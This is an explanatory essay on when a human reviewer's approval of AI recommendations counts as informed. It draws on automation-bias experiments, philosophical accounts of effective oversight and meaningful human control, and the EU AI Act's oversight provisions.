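# When a human reviewer's sign-off on AI advice counts as informed

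## Signing off on AI advice and the ways it goes wrong

In human review of AI advice, software recommends a decision and a human reviewer must approve, change or refuse it before it takes effect. Hospitals use this process for diagnoses and prescriptions, insurers and public agencies for claims and benefits, and software teams for AI-written code. The decision the reviewer records is the sign-off. It counts as informed when she reached it by weighing the recommendation against evidence she could check, with real power to refuse. Much of the difficulty is that informed and uninformed sign-offs can look the same in the record.

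A radiologist opens a screening mammogram and sees nothing that worries her, but the hospital's software has marked a small patch of tissue as suspicious. She can recall the woman for more tests or report the scan as clear, and she signs the report either way.

The hospital wants her signature to serve three purposes. She should catch the software's errors, since some boxes will enclose harmless tissue. She should add information the software never had, such as a biopsy at that spot last year that would explain the patch as a scar. And she should be an identifiable person who answers to the patient. NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims for the health service in England, advises that clinicians who use AI for care, diagnosis or treatment owe the patient a duty of care.

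These aims require different things of the radiologist. She can supply the fact about the biopsy without any skill at spotting the software's mistakes. To catch an error, she must be able to tell from something other than the software's output that the output is wrong. Her signature makes her just as responsible even if she never looked at the scan. Responsibility is therefore the easiest aim to achieve, and a hospital can achieve it without achieving either of the others.

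Rejecting AI advice can take a reviewer more work than accepting it. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon et al., 2026) describes an endocrinologist who judges a thyroid nodule to be a benign cyst while an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. If she accepts the flag, the patient may undergo needless and possibly harmful care. If she overrides it, wholly or in part, she has to document and justify skipping the biopsy and reassure the patient, and she faces liability for the delay if the tool was right.

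### Four outcomes, and why they are not enough

The simplest way to grade a sign-off is to compare it with the correct answer once that is known. The software's advice was either right or wrong, and the reviewer either accepted or rejected it, so there are four possible outcomes. The names in the table come from *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment on how people use AI advice.

| | The AI is right | The AI is wrong |
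|---|---|---|
| **Reviewer accepts** | Correct adherence: she recalls a woman who has cancer | Detrimental adherence, or over-reliance: she recalls a healthy woman |
| **Reviewer rejects** | Detrimental override, or under-reliance: she clears a woman who has cancer | Corrective override: she spares a healthy woman the tests |

Over-reliance is accepting a wrong recommendation, and under-reliance is rejecting a right one. The two errors seldom do equal harm. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025), a study of community health workers, treats over-reliance as more serious because a worker who rejects a correct answer falls back on her training and her supervisors, while one who acts on a wrong answer may give the wrong dose. That ranking holds when the reviewer has something sound to fall back on, but it reverses in the table above, where under-reliance sends a woman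 home with an untreated cancer and over-reliance puts a healthy woman through some anxious days and perhaps a biopsy.

Researchers often call the sum of the two good cells appropriate reliance, and *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* shows how this score can mislead. Its participants received advice that was correct on 75% of trials. With the plainest display, 61.8% of their decisions fell in the good cells. With the richest display, which broke the advice down by type of input and added explanations, 66.9% did. The score rose because people with the rich display were readier to follow the AI, which was usually right, and not because they judged its advice better. They accepted correct advice more often (77.4% of the time against 67.8%) but rejected wrong advice less often (35.4% against 43.8%). A participant who accepted all the advice without reading it would have scored 75%, higher than any group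 in the experiment.

So a reviewer can approve correct advice blindly. Conversely, the endocrinologist may examine the nodule properly, find good grounds to call it a cyst, reject the flag and still be wrong. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) calls the four-cell method outcome-graded reliance and objects that the grade depends on a fact that emerges only afterwards. It proposes grading the reviewer's strategy instead, so that she relies appropriately if she defers to the AI when its expected performance is better than her own.

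Judging by expected performance is fairer to the person deciding, but it leaves a gap for sign-off. If the software beats the radiologist on average, a strategy of accepting every box would pass, and the hospital might as well remove her from the process. She can rely on expected performance to decide whom to believe when she knows nothing specific about the case, but she usually does know something. Whether she used that knowledge can't be determined from her results or her general policy, only from how she reviewed the case.

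Some researchers record what the person thought before the advice arrived, to see whether the advice changed anything. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) counts over-reliance only when someone started with the right answer and switched to the AI's wrong one. By the same logic, someone who started with a wrong answer and rejected correct advice shows incorrect self-reliance. This method does not help when the person and the AI agreed from the start, which in a good screening service would be most of the time. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, makes the related point that the rate of agreement with the AI does not show how the advice influenced anyone. It also found that 20 of the 22 experiments used novices, so the measures have had little testing on the professionals who sign off.

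### Understanding, agreeing and adopting

One problem is that a signature may stand for understanding, agreement or adoption. A radiologist *understands* the software's recommendation to recall a woman if she can say what the software marked, what the mark is meant to indicate and what would count against that reading. She *agrees* if she believes that the marked patch is suspicious. She *adopts* the recommendation if she recalls the woman, and only this step necessarily shows in the record.

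Any of them can occur without the others. She may understand exactly why the software boxed the scar and disagree because she knows about the biopsy. Or she may agree without understanding. If she also had a doubt about that breast, the box may seem to confirm it, and she may not notice that it marks a different spot. This mistake is easy to make because agreement removes the motive to look further. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites earlier research in which agreeing with an AI's conclusion made people scrutinize its reasoning less. When reviewer and software are both wrong, the result is false confirmation, which makes her more confident in her error.

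She may also adopt the advice without agreeing with it. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* cites other work in which people accepted advice despite reservations about the system that gave it, and the endocrinologist's paperwork suggests one reason people might do this.

The problem is starker in software engineering, where coding agents, AI systems that write and run programs with little supervision, often stop to ask a person to approve a command. Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, observes that several of them do so when the person has no realistic way to assess the consequences in the time available. He argues that someone who understands nothing can satisfy a rule that asks only for approval or refusal. He does not conclude that short approvals are bad, since a single word can follow real deliberation if the reasoning is on record and the approver has read it. The length of a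 reviewer's comment is therefore poor evidence of whether the sign-off was informed.

### Automation bias, from the cockpit to the clinic

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated output instead of finding and weighing the evidence oneself. Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, quote an older wording in which the machine's cues become a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing", where "heuristic" means a mental short cut.

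Automation bias leads to two types of error. In an error of commission, the reviewer follows wrong advice without checking it or despite evidence against it. For example, a radiologist might recall a healthy woman solely because the software drew a box on the image of one breast. In an error of omission, the reviewer misses something because the software did not flag it, as when the radiologist overlooks a tumour in the other breast, where there was no box.

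Omission is the easier of the two to forget because the screen shows no recommendation to accept or refuse, but she signs the unmarked scans too. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* notes that automation bias is reportedly strongest when the machine advises that a case is normal. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, Sánchez (2026) describes a small experiment in which breast-screening readers found fewer of the cancers the AI had missed when they used it than when they worked unaided.

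The classic experiment, reported in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), used a simulated flight task. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, describes the design in detail. Eighty undergraduates used a joystick to keep a moving target centred while they watched four gauges and a map. They pressed a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point. Half also had an automated aid that announced these events and told them which button to press. The experimenters warned this half that the aid could fail and assured them that the gauges and the map were always accurate.

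Across 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on six others. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although the correct reading was on the same screen.

The aided group still did better on average over the whole session, with 88.67 correct responses against 83.68, even though the aid created errors that hardly occurred without it. The students also didn't overestimate the aid. They thought it announced about 81% of events, when the true figure was 94%, so their errors did not come from believing it was perfect.

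To find out why people in the flight task had erred, Skitka gave other participants written scenarios in which a computer and a set of gauges disagreed, with the reliability of each stated side by side. These participants showed no general preference for the computer. She concluded that people in the flight task had failed to look at the gauges, rather than looking and then discounting them. This may be only part of the explanation. Lyell and colleagues cite studies in which some people called up all the information they needed and still followed the wrong advice, an effect known as "looking but not seeing". Putting the evidence in plain view should therefore help reviewers who would otherwise not look at it, but may do little for those who look without taking it in.

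A second person did not help either. In a follow-up with 48 pairs and 48 individuals, the pairs made as many errors of both types as the individuals did.

Professional pilots behaved much as the students had. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), virtually all of them shut down an engine in simulated flights in response to a false fire message, after being reminded that five other indicators of fire were available. Yet in a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said that such a message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

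Medical researchers took up the idea as clinical software spread. Early studies found omission errors among readers of mammograms with computer-aided detection, and commission errors among doctors who used computer readings of heart tracings. *Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2011) then reviewed the field with a focus on health care. Lyell and colleagues tested prescribing by giving 120 senior medical students nine simulated cases, each with one dangerous prescription in a list of drugs. In some cases the software checked the list correctly, in some it missed the danger and raised an alarm about a safe drug, and in some there was no software. Students missed fewer dangers with correct alerts than with no software, and more with faulty software, even though they had been told to double-check every alert against a drug reference one click away. *Black Box Warning*, an article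 on language models in infectious-disease medicine, cites a study in which clinicians accepted a quarter of the computer's false diagnoses of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, and some patients received unnecessary drugs as a result.

Automation bias and over-reliance are better kept apart, though many writers merge them, and Goddard and colleagues define automation bias as a tendency towards over-reliance. Over-reliance is the acceptance of a wrong recommendation, and automation bias is one cause of it. A reviewer who weighs everything available can still be deceived into accepting a wrong recommendation, which is over-reliance without automation bias. Alberdi and colleagues, writing about alerting systems in health care, warn that the word "over-reliance" can lead managers to misdiagnose the problem as a fault in the user's attitude and turn to training or new procedures,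 which do not address all the causes.

### The complaint of 2026

All this was known, at least in outline, well before the current generation of AI, but institutions now rely more on the reviewer. Toro-Tobon and colleagues note that the US Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs, and argue that this is moving responsibility for safety from developers to doctors who already work at the limits of their time and attention.

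In a harsher critique, the June 2026 *Lancet* viewpoint *Who's really in the loop?*, Abulibdeh and colleagues argue that time pressure, automation bias and institutional constraints often reduce human review to cursory approval, making oversight "symbolic rather than substantive". They give three reasons for the failure: clinicians' working conditions leave no room to question an algorithm's output, AI can amplify existing inequities on a larger scale than any earlier tool, and oversight built around one neutral reviewer misses harms to people who face several disadvantages at once. In poorer countries, where a clinician may have a very large number of patients and few diagnostic resources, they consider it unrealistic to presume that a human is always available, and say that a scheme relying on this could add risk.

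The viewpoint is an argument and does not establish how often review is empty. More time and better tools could, in principle, address its concern about working conditions. They would do little about inequity, because a clinician sees one patient at a time and cannot see a pattern across thousands. Sánchez gives a similar example of a sepsis-prediction model that hundreds of US hospitals had deployed. The model missed two-thirds of cases, and routine use did not reveal this. Abulibdeh and colleagues accordingly propose remedies that go beyond the individual reviewer. They want AI treated as one input among several in clinical deliberation, community-owned bodies with authority to suspend harmful systems, and liability for the organisations that design and deploy the tools.

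An essay in *JAMA* that August, reported by Medical Economics, raises the opposite objection to human review. It argues that where AI alone consistently outperforms people alone, a human who corrects the AI is likely to make the results worse. If this is right, being more diligent won't solve the problem, because even a conscientious reviewer will override more good advice than bad. The claim applies only where the AI is consistently better, and it mainly concerns review meant to catch errors. A radiologist who knows about last year's biopsy can still add information that a stronger system lacks.

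## Setting the test: what an informed reviewer must know and be able to do

Whether a radiologist's corrections do more good than harm depends partly on what she knows and can do when she signs. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) is the fullest attempt to list what she needs, and it draws on psychology, law, philosophy and computer science.

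They take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and ask when one person can reliably do that. On their definition, a person's oversight is effective if and only if she meets four conditions. She must have causal power, meaning that there is an action that would avert the harm; self-control, meaning that she is able to carry it out; epistemic access, meaning that she knows the harm is coming and which action would stop it; and fitting intentions, meaning that she wants to stop it.

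### Four conditions and how a sign-off can fail each

A reviewer has causal power if she can "establish a sufficient causal connection to the relevant aspect of the world", meaning that what she does makes a difference. Suppose the radiologist recognises the marked patch as the scar from last year's biopsy and reports the scan as clear, but the booking system sent the recall letter as soon as the software drew its box, and nobody withdraws letters. She knew the facts, she was alert and she meant well, but her decision changed nothing. Sterz and colleagues call such a choice a pseudo-option, as distinct from a real but unattractive one. The endocrinologist who must write a justification before she can skip a biopsy has an unattractive option. She still has causal power, though enough paperwork could make the two kinds of option the same in practice.

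Epistemic access means that reviewers have "sufficient knowledge of their decision situation". A reviewer needs to know roughly what the system is doing, what could go wrong, how she can intervene and what would follow if she did. She can be unsure about much else. Only this condition fails when another hospital did the biopsy and the radiologist can't open its records. She is free to clear the scan and would do so if she knew what was in them, but she calls the woman back. Sterz and colleagues add that understanding a system's inputs can matter as much as understanding its outputs. A radiologist who doesn't realise that the software never sees pathology reports may assume that it has already allowed for the scar.

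Self-control means the radiologist can choose any course open to her and follow through. At the end of a double shift, she may know from the pathology report that the patch is a scar and still confirm the recall because she has fallen into a rhythm over the previous forty cases. Sterz and colleagues give the example of someone who oversees a fleet of self-driving vehicles, a job so dull that a normal person's mind will wander. They count a worker who slams the stop button milliseconds before a robot injures a colleague as fully self-controlled, so acting fast doesn't rule out self-control.

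Someone can meet these three conditions and still sign badly on purpose. The radiologist may see the scar and recall the woman anyway, because she believes that patients sue over missed cancers and never over recalls. Her intentions then don't fit her role. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* gives a harsher example, a racist who oversees a university admissions system and overrides it whenever it ranks people of colour highly. Conflicts of role are probably more common. A manager may have to guard against unfair hiring and also pick the candidates who look best on paper, and a reviewer whose department counts her cases per hour faces a similar conflict.

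### Responsibility needs a real choice

Sterz and colleagues argue that causal power, epistemic access and self-control together make a person morally responsible. They therefore equate effectiveness with moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. If they are right, a hospital that wants a reviewer to be morally responsible must give her the power, the knowledge and working conditions in which she can concentrate, not just ask for her signature. They warn against reading the formula as a statement of law, so a radiologist might still be made a scapegoat, legally answerable for a recall she had no means of preventing.

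In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) studied how people feel when their job is to decide but their choice is restricted. The 274 participants, recruited online, watched ten short videos of a delivery drone that ran into problems such as bad weather. They had up to seven seconds each time to pick one of six actions or reject them all. A simulated AI greyed out actions it classed as unsafe, leaving one group with all six options and the others with four, two or one. For the first nine flights, the right action was always among those left. On the tenth, every action led to a crash, so every participant had a failure to judge themselves by.

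People with a single option felt less responsible than people with two, four or six. They also felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker link between their own actions and the crash. The groups with two, four and six options did not differ in how responsible they felt. Participants with one option decided faster and more accurately than the rest, as expected, because the only button they could use was the correct one. They could still have refused, but across all groups people rejected every available action in fewer than 2% of decisions, probably because doing nothing could not save the drone.

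The participants were novices in a simulation with no real consequences, and a person can feel responsible without being so. Still, the set-up resembles some real sign-off screens. An engineer may have to choose between approving a coding agent's command and halting the job, which solves nothing. The radiologist is better placed, because refusing the recall leads to a real alternative, a clear report. Two options preserved the feeling of responsibility as well as six did, which is useful to designers who want to remove bad choices. But Faas and colleagues point out that designers may also be tempted to keep reviewers feeling responsible by leaving them a choice that makes no difference.

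One weakness of the four conditions is that the standard for epistemic access is hard to apply before the outcome is known. Sterz and colleagues hold that a reviewer has enough epistemic access as long as she knows enough to achieve her objectives. If a rested, willing radiologist with the whole record in front of her misses the scar, one can always conclude afterwards that her access was insufficient. Sterz and colleagues defend the vagueness as deliberate because a factory robot and an admissions tool need different degrees of oversight, and they leave open how much is enough. Their proposal is conceptual, and they did not test whether reviewers who meet the conditions catch more errors.

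### What two shorter lists add

Davy van de Sande, Nicoleta Economou-Zavlanos and Michel van Genderen propose a different set of four requirements for medical AI. According to Duke Health's *Comment*, which summarises their 2026 commentary in *npj Digital Medicine*, a reviewer needs knowledge of the system, time to assess its outputs, authority to challenge its recommendations and the practical ability to intervene. *From model failure to system harm* and *Preventive governance for patient‐centred medical AI* give what is apparently the same list in more abstract terms, with "cognitive space" in place of time. "Cognitive space" may be the better term, since a reviewer can have enough time but be too distracted to use it.

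The longer account by Sterz and colleagues also includes time, but only as an influence on the other conditions. Making it a separate condition is practical, because a manager can measure minutes much more easily than epistemic access. The medical list also splits causal power into the authority to disagree with the software and the technical means to do so. A junior radiologist may have a working button for "clear" but need a consultant's permission to disagree with the software, while the consultant may have full authority but a screen that won't let her change the result. The list doesn't cover motive, so a radiologist with ample time, knowledge and authority who recalls the woman out of self-protection would still satisfy it.

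*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018), which is mainly about weapons that select their own targets, sets two necessary conditions for meaningful human control. Both apply to the whole arrangement of people and machines. The first, tracking, requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances, so that it would behave differently if those reasons were different. The second, tracing, requires that what the system does can be traced back to at least one person who designs or uses it and who has "a proper moral and technical understanding" (*Meaningful human control*, 2021) of its behaviour and effects.

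Tracking also depends on whose reasons count, and *Epistemic Justice as a Condition for Meaningful Human Control Over Medical AI* (Pozzi and Santoni de Sio, 2026) includes those of patients. *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* (Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma, 2026) gives an invented case of a 75-year-old with a small clot in the lung, a history of bleeding from the gut, and a fear of blood thinners after bad experiences with them. An AI system recommends a full dose of blood thinners, while Dr Parker would rather give no treatment and monitor closely. If the decision didn't take the patient's fear into account, tracking would fail, even if the doctor had time, power and the best intentions. This could be classed as missing knowledge, but a hospital that worked through the other two lists might never look for it.

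Reasons also differ in how close they are to the action. According to *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026), a system can track the near reasons perfectly and fail on the distant ones. In breast screening, the near reason for drawing a box around a patch of tissue is that it looks suspicious, and the distant reason is that women should live longer and better. Suppose many of the boxes enclose real growths that would never have harmed anyone. A radiologist who checks only whether each patch is suspicious will approve them all, correctly by that standard, and never notice that many of them don't help women live longer or better.

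Tracing bases responsibility on choices made before the review. The standard example is a drunk driver who can't control the car when he crashes but is responsible because he chose to drink. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply the idea to pilots, who by default defer to a collision-avoidance system in a split-second emergency. A pilot should check beforehand, or have someone check for him, that the cockpit will let him do what he ought to do. If he skips the check and then can't do it, he may be to blame. The same reasoning helps with a case that is difficult for Sterz and colleagues. A radiologist who signs without opening the scan lacks knowledge, so on a strict reading of their definition she isn't morally responsible. Tracing attributes responsibility to her because she chose not to look, or to whoever wrote the timetable if it made looking impossible.

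Tracking and tracing are too loose to judge a single signature, though. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a system can be under meaningful control without always tracking its operator's reasons, as long as it sufficiently tracks the reasons of designers, legislators or others along the chain. A hospital with an excellent safety engineer and a radiologist who signs without reading could, in principle, satisfy both conditions. The list from Sterz and colleagues is the better starting point for judging one reviewer, but it should state the time and authority requirements explicitly. Tracing can then help find out who caused a failure.

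### How far the comparison with informed consent goes

None of these lists includes "informed" among its conditions. The Montreal Declaration, a 2018 statement of principles for AI, uses the word in principle 9.2, which Pozzi and colleagues quote. Under this principle, where time and circumstance permit, a human being must take the final decision on matters that affect a person's life, quality of life or reputation, and that decision should be "free and informed". Freedom here means roughly causal power and self-control. The full phrase recalls the consent that doctors seek from patients.

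Medical ethicists commonly break informed consent into disclosure, understanding, voluntariness and authorisation. The doctor tells the patient what the treatment involves, and the patient understands this and gives permission without being forced. A reviewer needs a counterpart to each element. The hospital should tell her what the software is for and how often it errs, and she should understand what that means for the case she is reviewing. Nobody should punish her for refusing. Her signature should be what allows the recommendation to take effect, so the booking system should not act on it before she signs. *Preventive governance for patient‐centred medical AI* argues that a patient's right to refuse is meaningful only if there is a reasonable alternative, and the same applies to a reviewer.

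But a patient has no duty to check her surgeon's advice. She can decline to hear the details and let the surgeon decide, and on most accounts her consent is still valid. She is entitled to make bad decisions about her own body. A radiologist who lets the software decide has failed to do her job, and the risk falls on a patient who may never have heard of the software. A patient can also refuse treatment out of superstition, but a reviewer who rejects the software's advice needs a reason that serves the patient.

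Disclosure also does less for a reviewer than for a patient. If a doctor conceals a risk, the patient who relied on him has done nothing wrong. A reviewer can't rely as fully on the manufacturer's leaflet. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven hold that users have an obligation to check whether a system lets them do what they ought to do, and that designers have a matching obligation not to make that check impossible. So a patient can be informed largely through what other people do for her, but a reviewer has to do some of the checking herself.

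### Must she understand the reasons, or know the track record?

On one view, the reviewer must understand the reasons for the particular recommendation she is checking. *Artificial intelligence, epistemic authority, and emerging risks in veterinary clinical decision-making* summarises two arguments for this view. Chan argues that even a reliable system may undermine respectful care if the doctor can't explain its decisions to the patient. Kerasidou and Kerasidou argue that medical authority rests on theoretical understanding and clinical justification as well as on finding statistical patterns.

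The philosopher Alex John London disagreed in 2019, arguing that patients suffer when people value explanations above careful testing. *Putting explainable AI in context* quotes him describing the opacity of powerful AI systems as "not radically different from routine aspects of medical decision-making". Doctors prescribed aspirin for some seventy years because it worked, before anyone knew how it relieves pain. In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) likewise argue that opaque systems pose less of a problem for knowledge than many scholars believe. *From understanding to justifying* explains their position, computational reliabilism, as the view that people are better justified in trusting an algorithm's outputs if it consistently produces valid ones. They can judge this from indicators such as the methods, standards and metrics behind its design, data, use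 and maintenance. On this view, a radiologist could sign in good conscience without knowing why the software drew its box, provided she had well-founded knowledge that it was reliable.

A track record alone doesn't show which cases the software got wrong, because it is the same for every case. If the software is right about nine boxes in ten, the radiologist can expect one wrong box in every ten, but she doesn't know which. If that figure is all she has, she must treat all ten boxes alike, and her signature adds nothing. Reliabilism tolerates occasional errors as long as the process is reliable overall. That is sensible for someone deciding whether to buy the software, but the reviewer's job is to catch those errors.

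An AI system may also have a good record for the wrong reason. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven retell the case of an image classifier that always told wolves from huskies. Most of the wolves in its photographs stood in snow and the huskies did not, so it had learned to detect snow. Tests on similar photographs would have kept confirming its reliability until someone included a husky in snow.

Reliabilists can fairly reply that the software should be tested in more varied conditions, with results reported separately for each. Suppose testing shows that 95% of the software's boxes are correct in ordinary tissue and 60% are correct over old scars. A radiologist who knows this, and who knows about the biopsy, has good grounds to doubt this box even if she doesn't understand how the software works. Knowledge of reliability can take the place of reasons if it is detailed enough, but someone must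 first have measured the reliability and told her the results.

Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, find some of Durán and Jongsma's arguments compelling but raise another objection, that there is a gap between good grounds for believing an output (epistemic justification) and good grounds for acting on it (normative justification). In the lung-clot case, even high reliability doesn't settle how much risk of bleeding this patient should run. Durán and Jongsma, in *Response to our reviewers*, list among their critics' common worries that reliability may be necessary but not sufficient for trust.

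Requiring reasons also raises a serious problem, because the reviewer may be unable to get them. Many systems work in ways that no person can follow, and the explanations that designers attach afterwards are reconstructions. Pozzi and colleagues cite research that casts doubt on whether these explanations improve understanding, and some that suggests they can create a false sense of justification. A radiologist who reads a plausible explanation of the patch may then be worse off than one who knows only that a tenth of the boxes are wrong. Rudin's answer, according to *Putting explainable AI in context*, is that developers could in principle replace any such system with an interpretable one. London counters that interpretable models often take far longer to train.

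"The reasons for the recommendation" can mean either what happened inside the software to produce the box or the evidence that this woman should come back for tests. The radiologist can't inspect the software's workings, but she may have the evidence, in the edges of the patch, last year's scan and the pathology report. London's comparison with aspirin is a reason not to demand an explanation of those workings, but it has little bearing on whether to demand the evidence.

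Some who favour deference would still object that Dr Parker's own look at the evidence is a liability if the software is better at this than she is. Pozzi and colleagues discuss a version of this argument by Bjerring and Busch, who hold that a doctor is epistemically obliged to align her verdict with that of a superior AI system. Pozzi and colleagues respond that accuracy alone doesn't make a system an authority, partly because the doctor and the system draw on different evidence. The system can compare the patient with many similar ones, while Dr Parker has heard the patient describe the earlier trouble with blood thinners. They add that, on one definition, treating a source as an authority means taking its word as a reason to disregard one's other evidence. A reviewer who treats the software that way is no longer reviewing its advice. These points don't refute the claim that Dr Parker might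 do worse than the software on average.

The reviewer doesn't need to understand how the system works, but if her task is to catch errors, she needs more than an overall accuracy figure. She needs information about the particular case that could count against the recommendation. Some tasks offer very little. For example, a sepsis score may combine so many measurements that no doctor can check it by looking at the patient. The doctor can still consider whether the patient resembles those on whom the hospital tested the system, and whether she knows anything that the system's inputs leave out. But her sign-off doesn't verify the score itself, so a hospital that wants it checked has to rely on testing.

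### The counterfactual test

The philosopher Robert Nozick introduced the idea of tracking to explain what separates knowledge from a lucky true belief. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate it with tennis. You are watching the Wimbledon final, and Federer is about to beat Nadal. While you make coffee, it starts to rain, and the broadcaster switches to a recording of last year's final between the same players. You come back, see Federer serving for the match, turn off the television and conclude that he is the champion. Play later resumes and he does win. Your belief was true and you had decent grounds for it, but you would have believed the same thing if he had lost. On Nozick's account, a true belief counts as knowledge only if you would not hold it if it were false and would hold it if it were true.

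Blind approval of good advice has the same defect. The radiologist recalls a woman who does have cancer, but would have recalled her whatever the scan showed. If Nozick's conditions applied directly to sign-off, the radiologist would have to refuse whenever the recommendation is wrong and approve whenever it is right. That is too much to ask, because some harmless lumps look exactly like tumours on a scan, however carefully she reads it. It is more reasonable to test which evidence would have changed the reviewer's decision and whether she could have seen it.

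The first part of the test concerns the radiologist's decision as she actually made it, at the speed she was working. If no evidence would have changed that decision, the sign-off was not informed, even if the outcome was good. In the flight experiment, the gauges often made no difference to what the students did. The second part concerns how the hospital has arranged the work. A radiologist who would have cleared the scan if she had known about the biopsy passes the first part. She fails the second if she couldn't reach the record or had no time to open it, and the fault lies with whoever put it out of reach. To have "seen" the evidence, she must also have recognised what it means. The test assumes that her decision takes effect, so passing it doesn't make up for a lack of causal power.

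The test also works outside medicine. For an engineer asked to approve a command, the decisive evidence might be the list of files it will delete. If the approval prompt shows only the command, and she can't work out the list in the time she has, her approval isn't informed, even if the files turn out to be safe to delete.

The test also works where nobody can say which decision was right. For the clot in the lung, for example, clinical guidelines leave room for the doctor's discretion. Dr Parker might have accepted the full dose if the patient had never had a bleed, or if the clot had been large. If so, and if she had looked at the history and the scan, her refusal was informed. Her decision would have been just as informed if the system's advice had prompted her to reconsider and choose a short course of blood thinners.

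A hospital can test whether the pathology report affects decisions by giving comparable radiologists the same scan and the same recommendation, some with the report and some without it. Asking the reviewer what would have changed her mind is unreliable. After the simulated engine fires, the airline pilots stated a stricter rule than the one they had followed. Nobody can repeat Tuesday's decision under different conditions to see what she would have done, either.

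## Checking the legal requirements for human review

Courts and regulators can't rerun a past decision, so most rules on human review deal with things an inspector can examine, such as the software's instructions, the reviewer's training and her authority to refuse. The European Union's AI Act directly regulates the oversight of high-risk systems. Data protection law gives people rights against decisions in which no human took a real part. In deciding which medical software to regulate, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) considers whether clinicians can review the software's advice. Negligence law applies after a patient has been harmed.

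### What the EU AI Act requires

An AI system can count as high-risk under the Act in two ways. It may be a product, or a safety component of one, that needs outside certification. Most diagnostic software falls into this group, including the radiologist's mammogram software. A system may also count because it serves a purpose listed in Annex III, such as hiring, credit scoring or deciding who receives public benefits, which covers a caseworker's benefits tool. A coding agent that asks an engineer to approve a command usually belongs to neither group, so these duties seldom apply to software teams.

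Article 14 requires the provider, the company that develops and supplies the system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Article 14(4) lists five things the reviewer must be able to do, so far as "appropriate and proportionate".

Under point (a), she must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations and monitor it for anomalies, so she should learn if the mammogram software performs badly over old scars. Point (b) covers staying aware of automation bias. Point (c) covers interpreting the output correctly, so she should know whether an "80" beside a box means an 80% chance of cancer or something else. Point (d) covers deciding not to use the system in a particular case, or disregarding, overriding or reversing its output. Under point (e), she must be able to intervene or to halt the system safely with a stop button or similar means, which matters more for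 a robot than for mammogram software.

Points (d) and (e) correspond roughly to causal power, and (a) and (c) to epistemic access. The only point about self-control is the reminder in (b), and none of them covers motive.

Article 26(2) requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training, and authority, as well as the necessary support". This list does not mention time, so a hospital that gives its radiologists twenty seconds a scan could argue that it has complied with the wording, although a generous court might count time as support.

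None of these duties applies yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them when it entered into force on 27 July 2026, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will apply to Annex III systems such as the benefits tool from 2 December 2027, and to AI in certified products such as the mammogram software from 2 August 2028. The European Commission proposed the delay largely because harmonised standards, the technical specifications that providers can follow to show compliance, were behind schedule.

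### Three criticisms of the Act's approach

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) write in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that, to their knowledge, Article 14 is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. They doubt that the provision will do much about automation bias.

One criticism of point (b) is that it requires the provider to enable reviewers to "remain aware" of automation bias but doesn't require anyone to reduce it. Laux and Ruschemeier see a considerable risk that providers will treat this as a duty to notify reviewers, which a paragraph in the manual would satisfy. The flight and prescribing experiments support their worry, because many students in both followed bad advice despite warnings. Neither experiment proves that warnings are useless, since the students might have done even worse without them.

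Laux and Ruschemeier read the Article more strictly. They argue that because the Article requires oversight to be effective, a provider must find out whether its warnings work and, if they don't, take other measures that do. This is a reasonable reading of the Article as a whole, but it goes well beyond the words of point (b).

Laux and Ruschemeier also point out that, because point (b) mentions only excessive reliance, a provider could protect itself by designing software that encourages reviewers to reject its advice. The deployer and the people affected would then bear the consequences of the extra mistakes. They infer that the legislature considers a wrong rejection less serious than a wrong acceptance. That ranking is hard to defend in breast screening.

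The second criticism is that the duty falls on the wrong party. Psychologists attribute automation bias to many factors, including screen design, tiredness, workload, training and whether people must answer for their decisions. The provider controls the screen and the instructions, and the deployer controls much of the rest, including working hours. Yet point (b) binds only the provider. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest reading Article 26(2) together with Article 14, so that "competence" and "training" include awareness of automation bias, a reading they call plausible rather than certain.

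They find a further gap in Article 6(3), which lets a provider decide for itself that an Annex III system poses no significant risk. One permitted ground is that the system isn't meant to replace or influence an earlier human assessment without proper human review. But automation bias may make that review improper, and Article 14 doesn't apply once the system is exempt. The exemption isn't available for Annex III systems that profile individuals, which always count as high-risk.

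The third criticism is that awareness is hard to prove because it is a state of mind. It is rarely possible to tell from one bad decision that automation bias caused it. Psychologists normally detect the bias through experiments with many decisions, but re-enacting a hospital's working conditions for a lawsuit would usually cost too much. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that for now a court would have to rely on expert testimony about the conditions of the review. An expert might, for example, check the time stamps for decisions made too fast for anyone to have paid attention.

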